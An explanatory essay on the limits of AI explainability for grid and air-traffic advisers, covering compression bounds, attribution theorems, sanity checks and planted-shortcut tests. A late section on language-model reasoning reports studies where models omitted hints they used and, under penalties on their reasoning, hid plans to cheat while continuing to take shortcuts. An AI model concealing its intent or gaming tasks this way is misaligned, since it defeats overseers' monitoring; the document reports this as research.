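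The measure of performance here is *perplexity*, and lower is better. If the model gives probability Q(y | x) to the output y in situation x, the perplexity is 1/Q(y | x). A model that is certain of the right heading has a perplexity of 1, whose base-2 logarithm is 0 bits, while one that spreads its probability evenly over 16 headings has a perplexity of 16, or 4 bits.

They measure the complexity of the environment by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, written C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. A short program can print "turn left" a thousand times, but a program that prints a thousand unrelated headings can't be much shorter than the list itself. C(y | x) is well defined, but no general procedure can compute it.

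By their definition, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed interpretation program can use its text to calculate the probability of every model output to any desired precision. This excludes labels such as serial numbers, which identify a model uniquely but don't allow anyone to work out its behaviour.

Interpretability is the hardest of the four to define, and Suzuki and Wang avoid having to. They argue that an explanation must at least be short for a person to interpret it, so a proof that no short explanation exists also rules out an interpretable one. If e is a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour in situation x, then

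−log Q(y | x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed to encode one character (7 for plain English text), and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the situation or the output. In words, the log-perplexity plus the length of the explanation cannot fall below the complexity of the output, apart from small corrections. The same holds on average over all the situations the model meets.

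The proof uses the explanation as part of a compressed file. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the probability the model assigns to each output. A standard coding technique then gives likely outputs shorter codes, so y gets a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits. Together, the explanation and this code are enough to reconstruct y, so they amount to a program for y, which cannot be shorter than C(y | x). The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins, and the constant covers the decoder and the interpretation program.

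We can apply this to the 1,000 situations by treating the whole list as one input and the list of correct headings as one output. The table gives approximate figures in bits, without the corrections.

| Case | Complexity of the right answers | Log-perplexity | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated headings, model certain and right | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Unrelated headings, model gives the right one a probability of ½ | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
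| Unrelated headings, model picks at random | 4,000 | 4,000 | close to 0 |
| Headings follow a 200-bit rule, model certain and right | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The third row shows why performance has to be one of the conditions. A useless model can have a short and complete explanation, such as "it picks at random." A long explanation is unavoidable only when the right answers are complicated and the model gets them right.

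Suzuki and Wang conclude that complete fidelity is usually the condition to give up, because people cannot change the environment and will not accept a worse model or an unreadable explanation. They recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application, and they want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Looking inside the network does not remove the limit, because the same inequality applies when the internal states are counted as part of the output. Suzuki and Wang allow an exception when it is acceptable to replace the model with a simple surrogate. The explanation can then be complete, but performance suffers, and researchers have measured this trade-off for a grid controller.

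### Simpler means different somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, reached a related result with a much shorter argument. He treats an explanation as a function g that stands in for the model f, and measures the complexity of each by the length of its shortest program. If g is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

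The theorem guarantees only one disagreement and doesn't show where it is. It might involve a single aircraft in an empty sector at night, or two airliners converging at the same altitude. Rao therefore distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error. The average can never exceed the worst, so a limit on the worst error also applies to the average. An average figure, such as a surrogate tree's 97% agreement with its model, doesn't provide the same guarantee about the worst error.

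Rao also considers how long an explanation must be if some error is acceptable. One method, which works for any model whose output changes at a limited rate, is to divide the range of each input into steps and list one output for each combination. With ten steps per input, the list has 1,000 entries for a model with three inputs and 10²⁰⁰ for a model with 200. These figures are upper limits on the length required, since a model with a simple structure needs a far shorter explanation. The export model that subtracts load from wind takes one line to describe, however small the steps are.

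Suzuki and Wang's inequality depends on how complex the right answers are, so in a simple environment it allows a model to be both good and easy to explain. Rao's theorem depends instead on how complex the trained model is. A neural network may have learned a simple task in a complicated way, with irregularities left over from its training data, and a complete explanation would have to include them all.

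### How much of this applies in a control room

Operators rarely ask for a complete account of a model's behaviour and instead ask about the recommendation on the screen. Suzuki and Wang's inequality covers single situations, but the output is then one of 16 headings, with a complexity of about 4 bits plus a constant, and the inequality's corrections are larger than that. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, the sentence "In this situation it always recommends heading 350" is a completely faithful explanation of that decision, because it gives heading 350 a probability of 1 and every other heading 0. The explanation is short, but it gives no reason. A controller who asks why wants to know about other situations, such as whether the advice would be the same if the eastbound aircraft were slower. Answering that takes more than a description of one output but far less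 than a description of the whole model. Rao proves that, for a given complexity, the best explanation of a limited neighbourhood is never worse than the best explanation of the whole model.

For some systems, a single decision has a short explanation that leaves out nothing essential. *Why Not?* (2026) covers mission planning with an explicit optimisation model, in which engineers have written down every constraint. When a user asks why the plan omits an activity, the system forces the activity in and, if no feasible plan remains, finds a set of constraints that conflict. The explanation is sound because each cited constraint is in the model, complete because together they rule the activity out, and minimal because removing any one of them would make the activity possible again. A similar system for air traffic could answer "Why not turn right?" with two constraints, perhaps the separation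 minimum from a third aircraft and the edge of a military area. A neural network has no list of constraints to cite, so this method is available only if the designer builds the decision-making part differently.

Short explanations are not always usable. Suzuki and Wang justify their use of length with extreme cases. At 238 words a minute, a person reading nonstop for a year would get through about 4 billion bits, while a language model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 56 billion. Control room models can be much smaller. At the same rate, a person could read the 120,000 weights of a small network, at 16 bits each, in about four hours, but would still not understand the network. A controller with two minutes and no other tasks could read about 480 words.

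Within that limit, the choice of content matters more than the length. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) examines software that detects fake product reviews and highlights the words that most influenced its verdict. These highlights are brief and can be faithful to the model, but they mean little to people, who judge a review by criteria such as coherence and plausible detail. In a survey of 166 lay readers, explanations written around the readers' own criteria were rated easier to understand and more satisfying. These ratings do not show that the preferred explanations were faithful to the model.

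An explanation can also be short and complete but impossible to follow. Consider a grid adviser that simulates every possible switching action and recommends the one that minimises the load on the most heavily loaded line. That sentence fully describes its behaviour, but an operator could not use it to predict the next recommendation without running thousands of simulations. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time, a limitation that Suzuki and Wang acknowledge.

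The largest uncertainty is whether good advice in these fields is complex. Suzuki and Wang cannot measure an environment's complexity, and they infer that it is high from the history of language technology, where programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived. Aircraft and power flows obey equations that fit on a page, and controllers are taught rules for common conflicts, so much of a good policy may compress well. Explanations are also shorter when the reader is an expert. "Pass behind" is enough for a controller, while a layperson would need several paragraphs. In the proof, the reader's knowledge is part of the interpretation program, whose length is included in the constant c. For a small advisory system and a knowledgeable reader, that constant could easily exceed 4,000 bits, and the inequality would then impose no limit.

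However, the part of a model's behaviour that compresses well may not be the part that matters most. Suzuki and Wang construct an environment whose exact description can be made arbitrarily long. A simple model still performs almost perfectly in it, because the complications hardly affect the probabilities. On a power grid, the complications might be rare combinations of outages. A short rule could then describe a model's everyday behaviour very well but fail in emergencies, when operators most want advice.

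### Attribution scores and single decisions

The results on length have little bearing on single decisions, but another group of theorems applies to them directly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from attribution scores how the model would respond if one input changed a little. They considered every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

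Suppose models C and D each compute an alarm score from the flow on a line. Both return 0.2 at the baseline of 50 MW and 0.8 at today's flow of 300 MW. Because the method is complete, it must give the flow a score of +0.6 for both models. But near 300 MW, C's alarm score rises by 0.01 for each extra megawatt, while D's falls by 0.01. Reducing the flow to 290 MW would therefore lower C's alarm score to 0.7 and raise D's to 0.9. An operator can't tell from the +0.6 whether a small reduction in flow would lower the alarm score.

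If model C also returned 0.8 at the baseline, the flow would score zero, although the alarm would still respond to every megawatt near 300. Bilodeau and colleagues found a published analysis of clinical trials in which researchers misread Shapley values near zero as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect.

Their general theorem covers any number of inputs. Choose any behaviour near today's input and any score, and some model has both. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and then adjusts the model further away, towards the baseline, until the score comes out as required. A user trying to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart can make two errors. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the default hypothesis, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

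specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any rule that uses only the scores. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem has two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. Linear models are not rich enough, and the scores are informative for them.

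The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it rules out a guarantee that SHAP is reliable but does not prove that SHAP misleads about any particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input, about as well as guessing. Slopes and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

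Other methods can answer the operator's question. The slope of the output reliably shows whether the model responds to a sufficiently small change in an input, but that change may be smaller than any an operator can make. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly. To find out whether the alarm would clear at 290 MW, a program can run the model with 290 MW as the input. The scores in the example correctly divided the difference from the baseline among the inputs, but they did not answer the operator's question. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore has to specify which question the explanation answers.

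### Reliable models that do not work as the world works

Repeated runs can show how a model behaves near a decision, but not whether the way it reaches its answers matches how the grid or air traffic works. Oh and Jin describe this gap and argue that it would remain even if the model were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

They develop the argument through three cases. In the easiest to detect, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to recognise a viral lung infection in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers happened to correlate with the diagnosis. Swapping the markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the maps were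 faithful. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not show that lung tissue was a good reason for a diagnosis and the markers a bad one. To judge that, the researchers needed to know what radiologists look at and where the images had come from.

Oh and Jin then suppose that a misleading feature, such as the patient's position, goes with the diagnosis in every population anyone can test. A model that relies on position and one that relies on disease would make identical predictions in every test, so more data of the same kind would not show which feature a model uses. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but such a patient never turns up unless someone arranges it.

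Aviation has an advantage here because engineers can test an adviser in a simulator. Suppose in all the recordings, the northbound aircraft on one route was also the one that should pass behind the other. No test on those recordings could show whether an adviser that turned it left was using the route or the geometry. In a simulator, an engineer can swap the two aircraft's distances from the point where their paths cross and see whether the advice changes. But someone first has to suspect that the adviser is using the route, which takes knowledge of air traffic.

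In their last case, the model's outputs match the world everywhere and the model relies on nothing spurious. The gap remains because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, the two export models give the same answer in every possible grid state. A faithful explanation of each would be true of that model, but only model B's subtraction of load from wind matches how the flow arises.

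Some measurements suggest that such differences are common. *Signal or noise?* compares neural networks trained to classify heart traces using the same data but different random starting points. All performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter, the average was 0.57. The networks may have learned different internal representations, as the paper suggests, or the attribution methods may have added noise. Either way, an expert shown the map from one network could not assume that another equally accurate network would produce a similar one.

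Oh and Jin write about how scientists use explanations of models to draw conclusions about nature. They accept that a good record of predictions can justify believing a model's output even when scientists don't know how the model produced it. By the same reasoning, an operator may be right to follow advice from a well-tested model. But the record does not justify assuming that the grid works as an explanation of that advice describes, or that the model will work in conditions outside the tests. Engineers can still use the explanation as a source of hypotheses to test against theory or in a simulator.

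Designers can try to close the gap by building known physics into the model. Oh and Jin argue that this knowledge comes from the designer and constrains the model only down to the level of detail the designer specified. That may be enough for an operator, since a model that has to compute flows from wind and load cannot use the time of day in their place.

### When an explanation contradicts an expert

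Experts are often asked to judge a model by whether its reasons make sense. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a sound model with a correct explanation can fail this test. This can happen when the model uses *suppressor variables*, inputs that carry no information about the target themselves but help the model remove interference from another input. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

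The same thing can happen on a grid. Suppose a model estimates an area's wind output from its load and the flow on its export line. The flow equals wind minus load, so the best model adds the two inputs together. On an ordinary day the flow is 50 MW and the load 150 MW, which gives 200 MW of wind. Today the flow is 300 MW and the load 100 MW, which gives 400 MW. SHAP with independent replacement attributes +250 MW to the flow and −50 MW to the load. The estimate is exactly right and the scores describe the calculation correctly, but an engineer could reasonably object to the load's score because the area's electricity use has no effect on the wind. The model uses the load only to cancel its effect on the flow.

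Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, slopes and counterfactuals can all give weight to suppressors. The coefficients of a simple linear model can too, so choosing a readable model does not solve the problem. A common test of fidelity would confirm the suppressor's importance, because deleting it makes the predictions worse. They regard this as a failure of the methods when used to judge whether a model is sound. One could also say that the methods correctly describe what the model does, and that the error is to read a score as a claim about the world. The engineer would wrongly reject the wind model in either case.

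An explanation can clash with domain knowledge for three reasons. The explanation may be wrong about the model, for example because of its baseline or its limit on length. The model may be wrong about the world, as the X-ray networks were. Or the expert may be wrong, because the input has a role that is not obvious or because the model has found a real pattern that nobody knew about. The clash alone does not show which cause applies, and more than one may apply.

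Further tests can narrow it down. Suppose a model recommends a switching action on the grid, and the explanation attributes the advice mostly to the load of a distant town, which the engineer considers irrelevant. The engineer can first rerun the model with only that load changed. If the advice stays the same across the plausible range of loads, the explanation has probably overstated the town's importance. If the advice changes, the engineer can repeat the test and let the other measurements change as the physics requires. In the wind example, raising the load alone from 100 to 120 MW moves the estimate to 420 MW, but if the flow falls to 280 MW as it should, the estimate stays at 400 MW. An effect that disappears in this way indicates that the model uses the load to correct for its effect on another measurement. If the effect remains, a power-flow calculation can show whether the model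 is at fault or the town's load really alters which action is best, in which case the engineer has learned something about the grid.

These tests require access to the model, a simulator and time, so they suit developers and training staff better than an operator dealing with an overloaded line. During a shift, a puzzling explanation is a good reason to simulate the proposed action before accepting it, but it is weak evidence that the action is wrong.

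## Tests in which the true reason is known

Nobody knows for certain why a learned model on a working power grid made a particular recommendation, so to check whether explanations are correct, researchers have to set up cases where they know the reason. They can explain a model whose formula they wrote themselves, overwrite what a model has learned and see whether its explanations change, or plant a misleading clue in the training data and see whether the explanations reveal it.

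### Models with a known formula

Lago and colleagues describe a "white box check", in which an engineer applies an explanation method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, and compares the result with the model's rules. The same check on the two export models showed that conditional Shapley values gave credit to inputs that a model did not use.

Knowing a model's formula does not always settle which explanation is right. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. On a grid, X₁ could be a power station's output above its average, and X₂ the position of a switch that determines whether this extra power loads a line or relieves it. Suppose both are 1 today, so together they contribute 3. Three methods can then give X₁ different scores, all correctly calculated. A method that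 reveals only X₁ and averages over the switch positions gives 0, because the effect of X₁ is +3 in one position and −3 in the other. A method that starts with every input known and then removes X₁ gives 3. SHAP splits the joint effect equally between X₁ and X₂, which gives 1.5.

Herbinger and colleagues trace such differences to how a method treats inputs that act jointly and how it treats correlated inputs. They propose dividing the possible situations into regions where these choices matter little. In the region where the switch stays at +1, all three methods give X₁ a score of 3. A grid engineer might well prefer a separate explanation for each switch position, though a real network has far too many combinations of positions to explain each one separately.

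White-box checks can show that an explanation method gets a simple case wrong. Passing them is weaker evidence that the method works, because a method that handles four inputs correctly may still fail on a neural network with hundreds of inputs and a much less regular response.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The researchers used these concerns to define measures of agreement. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the fraction of the top k inputs that two explanations share, while *rank agreement* counts only those that also hold the same position in both lists.

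They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a network that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. For images, LIME and SHAP, which both scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the responses came from people who described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

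Some of this disagreement is harmless because a slope and a SHAP score measure different things, as the load in model B showed. Disagreement alone therefore can't identify a faulty method. Methods that agree may also misrepresent the model, since LIME and SHAP both depend on artificial inputs and can both be wrong at once.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same yes-or-no label. In more than a third of cases, the rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5. Tree-based models mostly agreed with one another, but trees and linear models often did not. A linear model cannot represent a joint effect like that of the power station and the switch, so it spreads the credit over other inputs. Both explanations may be faithful,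 because two models can agree on a label while computing quite different underlying scores. A supplier could therefore replace a control room's model with another that gives the same advice, and the operators could see different reasons for it.

### Scrambling what the model has learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a test that can be used without knowing the true reason for a decision. They computed saliency maps for a trained image classifier, replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, and computed the maps again. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network had learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network had to memorise wrong labels. A map that describes learned relationships should then look different from one for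 a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain slopes changed in both tests, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation produces a cleaner picture by discarding negative values while computing the slopes, but its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that uses no learned model.

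Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the map still showed a recognisable outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to those in the original. The method multiplies slopes by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map even when the slopes are meaningless. A heat map of an air traffic sector could mislead a controller in the same way. If the method multiplies by traffic density, it will highlight the busiest area whether or not the network has learned anything about conflicts.

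Later work softened these conclusions. An erratum on *sanity checks saliency*, the code page for the 2018 tests, withdraws the claim that Guided Backpropagation is completely unaffected by randomised weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a deeper problem with the choice of images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to it, and a trained network should use it too, so the saliency maps for the two networks can look alike even when the method is working properly.

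Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the correct saliency map was known and an untrained network would have no reason to produce it. In one, each image combined two pictures, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures before training and only the espresso afterward. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that comparing maps from trained and untrained networks may be too weak a test to show which of two methods is better.

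The result also depends on how one compares the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. After complete randomisation, the overlap between the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, so the brightest patches, where an operator would look, had moved. The cosine similarity between the maps was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure, but smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

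*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same idea to language models. It examined sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that people or programs can label. In many settings, components from trained networks and from networks with random weights received similar scores on standard measures of interpretability. A component with a sensible label, such as "overload", may therefore have little to do with what the network learned.

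A failed randomisation test is a good reason to investigate a method before using it. Sarpong and Commey point out that passing is necessary but not sufficient. A program that used the weights to seed a random pattern would produce a new picture for every scrambled network, so it would pass without explaining anything.

### Planted shortcuts

Planting a clue comes closer to what worries engineers, a model that gets good results for a bad reason. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used planted clues to test *explanation-guided learning*, where engineers mark the evidence a model ought to use and train the model to follow those marks. The approach would appeal to a grid company, whose engineers could mark line loadings as good evidence and penalise any explanation that pointed to the time of day.

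The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise ten types of garment. They planted one of three clues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The clue matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% by chance. They then tested the networks on images with random clues, and also on images that showed only the garment or only the clue. These last tests matter because a network may not use a planted clue. These networks did use the clues, and the more often a clue had matched the garment in training, the worse they performed when it was random.

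*Sufficiency* training adds training images in which everything except the garment is blank. Two other kinds of guidance act on the explanation instead. *Invariance* training penalises saliency outside the garment, and *alignment* training rewards saliency that matches the garment's outline. The team also tried training the network to be unsure when the garment was missing, and combining all four kinds of guidance.

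Sufficiency raised accuracy on images with random clues by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and it made the networks rely more on the garment when the clue was a square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the tint, which no mask can separate from the garment. Invariance and alignment raised the share of the explanation that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6. These accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of each kind of guidance using the same test. Several of the improved networks also did worse on images where the clue still worked, so anyone who tested them only on data like the training data would have preferred the networks that relied on the clue.

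The team computed explanations with six methods: plain slopes, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output. Plausibility improved mainly for the first three, which are all based on slopes, because the training had used plain slopes as its target.

To measure fidelity, they deleted parts of each image in order of their scores, once from the most important down and once from the least important up. If the scores are right, the network should change its answer early in the first case and late in the second. The measure is

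DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where n is the number of steps. Lᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps of deleting the least important parts, and 0 otherwise, and Mᵢ is the same for the most important parts. The cubed term gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the first counts 64 times as much as the last.

When the background matched the garment 95% of the time, sufficiency training improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the garment, but the fidelity score fell for all six methods. When the coloured square matched 95% of the time, the combined training improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations shifted towards the garment more than the network's actual reliance did. Before this training, an explanation that highlighted the square looked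 wrong but was accurate, because the network did use the square.

Measuring the fidelity score involves deleting pixels, which creates images unlike any in the training data, much as resetting one measurement creates an impossible grid state. Part of the fall may therefore reflect how the network reacts to damaged images. The pictures were also small and the clues obvious, so a method that finds a coloured square could still miss a subtler regularity, such as a maintenance schedule that coincides with low demand. Such tests can only include clues that someone has thought of.

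Even so, the experiment matters to anyone who reviews an adviser's explanations, because reasons that look right to a dispatcher are much weaker evidence of how the system works if engineers trained it to give such reasons. Changing the training data is a more direct remedy. A grid company worried that the system relies on the time of day could shuffle that input during training, so that it no longer predicts anything.

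### Attributions compared with physics

In energy, researchers can sometimes compare a model's reasons with a physical law. The power that a wind turbine extracts is

P = ½ · ρ · A · v³ · c_p

where ρ is the air density, A the area swept by the rotor, v the wind speed and c_p the share of the wind's power that the rotor captures. With c_p constant, 10% more wind gives 33% more power, and 10% denser air gives 10% more. At high wind speeds the turbine turns its blades to avoid exceeding the generator's limit, so these increases stop.

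In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) trained several kinds of model to predict the output of four 2 MW turbines from wind speed, air density and turbulence. They also built a simple physical model from the manufacturer's power curve and standard corrections. They computed Shapley values for every model and measured how closely each learned model's values correlated with the physical model's.

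The large neural network was the most accurate, with an average error of 33.6 kW against 43.8 kW for the physical model. But on one turbine, its most accurate version scored only 0.898 for agreement with physics, while the best models in the study reached 0.98. Most models handled wind speed well, but many mishandled turbulence. Networks with the same design and data also differed considerably, only because their training started from different random weights.

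Letzgus and Müller trained models on periods of two weeks to three months and tested them over a whole year. A model's error in ordinary testing, on held-back data from its training period, correlated only weakly (0.26) with its error over the year. Agreement with physics was a better guide, with a correlation of −0.63, meaning that models closer to the physics tended to make smaller errors. An engineer with only a few weeks of data could use agreement with physics to reject models that would do badly in other seasons.

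Letzgus and Müller acknowledge that the score penalises a learned model for improving on the physical model, which is crude. On two turbines, the learned models that outperformed the physical model by the most also differed from it the most. The physical model's attributions were also unrealistic near the wind speed at which the turbine starts. Letzgus and Müller therefore recommend using the score to reject models that clearly violate physics, rather than trying to maximise it.

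Comparing two models in this way tests the models more than the explanation method. To test the method, they added an effect of known size to the data. A turbine loses power when it doesn't face the wind squarely, so they simulated misalignment and checked whether the attributions recovered the loss in kilowatts. The attributions got the size of the loss wrong when the baseline was zero or the average of the training data, but were much closer when it was a correctly aligned turbine in the usual weather for that wind speed.

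In February, one badly misaligned turbine produced about 40 kW more than its normal curve predicts because favourable air conditions made up for the loss. In September, it produced roughly 100 kW less than predicted because of the weather, according to the attributions. An engineer who looked only at output would have missed the fault in February and inspected the turbine in September.

Forecasts are harder to check in this way. Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, explain a model that uses 48 hours of data to predict wind power for each of the next 24 hours. Each input variable has 48 × 24, or 1,152, attribution scores per forecast. They report that the scores match known physical relationships and daily patterns, but that reading them takes expertise and their complexity is an obstacle to routine use. The match is encouraging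 for the model and the method together, but testing the method separately would require planting a known effect in the data.

Engineers can also use attributions to look for errors in a physical model. *Integrating Physics and Data-Driven Approaches* (2025) adds a learned correction to a physical turbine model and uses SHAP to attribute the correction to its inputs. The scores suggest that the physical model should predict less power in warm weather and that it underestimates the effect of rotor speed. The first suggestion is easy to accept because warm air is thinner. The second needs more care because rotor speed depends partly on how much power the turbine captures, so a high score may reflect that dependence rather than a cause missing from the physical model.

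### Written reasons from language models

Developers now propose language models as assistants for operators. When such an assistant explains its recommendation, the explanation is more text from the same model, and training may have made it sound convincing without making it accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues expect the gap they found in images to be a growing problem with these assistants too.

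Researchers test a model's written reasons by asking it the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used a subtler hint, arranging the example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models of the time then chose A more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

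*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested later models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer systems have replaced both models, so these percentages are dated. The test may also be harsher than ordinary use, because a model can follow a hint without writing out its reasoning. On a long calculation, it may need the written steps to reach the answer, which makes them more likely to reflect what it did.

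Training can make the omissions worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning. Google reports a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after one training run mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged by the reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not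 penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. As in the clothing experiment, training aimed at the explanation changed the explanation more than the behaviour in both cases.

A developer could run the same kind of test on a control room assistant. The assistant would give advice on a few hundred recorded grid states twice, once with an added remark that the shift supervisor prefers switching at a particular substation. The developer would repeat each case to rule out random variation, then check whether the assistant's written reason mentioned the remark in the cases where the advice changed. Operators could not run this test during a shift, but the developer could tell them how often the assistant had left the remark out of its reasons.

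## Energy controllers explained by simpler models or by physics

Engineers who train a controller for a power grid have no known answer against which to check explanations of its decisions. Some approximate the controller with a simpler model and interpret that model instead. Others build the explanation from physics and the operating limits that any acceptable decision must stay within.

### A grid controller copied into a decision tree

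In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network to switch connections on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and chooses among 219 actions. They trained it for 200,000 simulated steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward favoured spare line capacity and long survival, and penalised overloads, illegal actions and blackouts.

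To collect training examples for the copy, the researchers ran the trained network and kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The network gives each action a probability, and for each state they drew three actions at random according to these probabilities instead of recording only the most probable one. The examples therefore reflect how the network's probabilities were spread across actions, but the same state can appear with three different actions, so some examples contradict one another.

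The researchers trained two imitators on these examples. One is a decision tree with 100 leaves, which are end points that each specify an action. The other is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees. An engineer could print the single tree on a few sheets of paper, but the forest is too large for anyone to read in full. The researchers then ran every controller through 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks each.

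| Controller | Nodes | Same first choice as the network | Network's first choice among its top three | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | – | – | – | 3 |
| Neural network | – | – | – | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 99.9% | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 93.8% | 59 |

The forest copied the network less well than the small tree did, although it can represent more complicated behaviour. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest averaged over the contradictory examples, while the small tree output the most common action.

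Both imitators also lasted longer than the network they copied, averaging 4,728 of 6,048 steps against its 3,884. One likely reason is that the network draws its actions at random, sometimes getting a poor one, while a tree always gives the same action in the same state. The comparison didn't include a version of the network that always took its most probable action, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the randomness.

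### What a single fixed action would achieve

The network strongly favours a few of the 219 actions. In the recorded data it took action 147, which reconfigures substation 8, about 2,700 times, and action 67, which reconfigures substation 3, about 1,540 times. A controller that recommends action 147 in every state is therefore a fairer baseline for the 78.3% agreement than random guessing, which would match less than 0.5% of the time.

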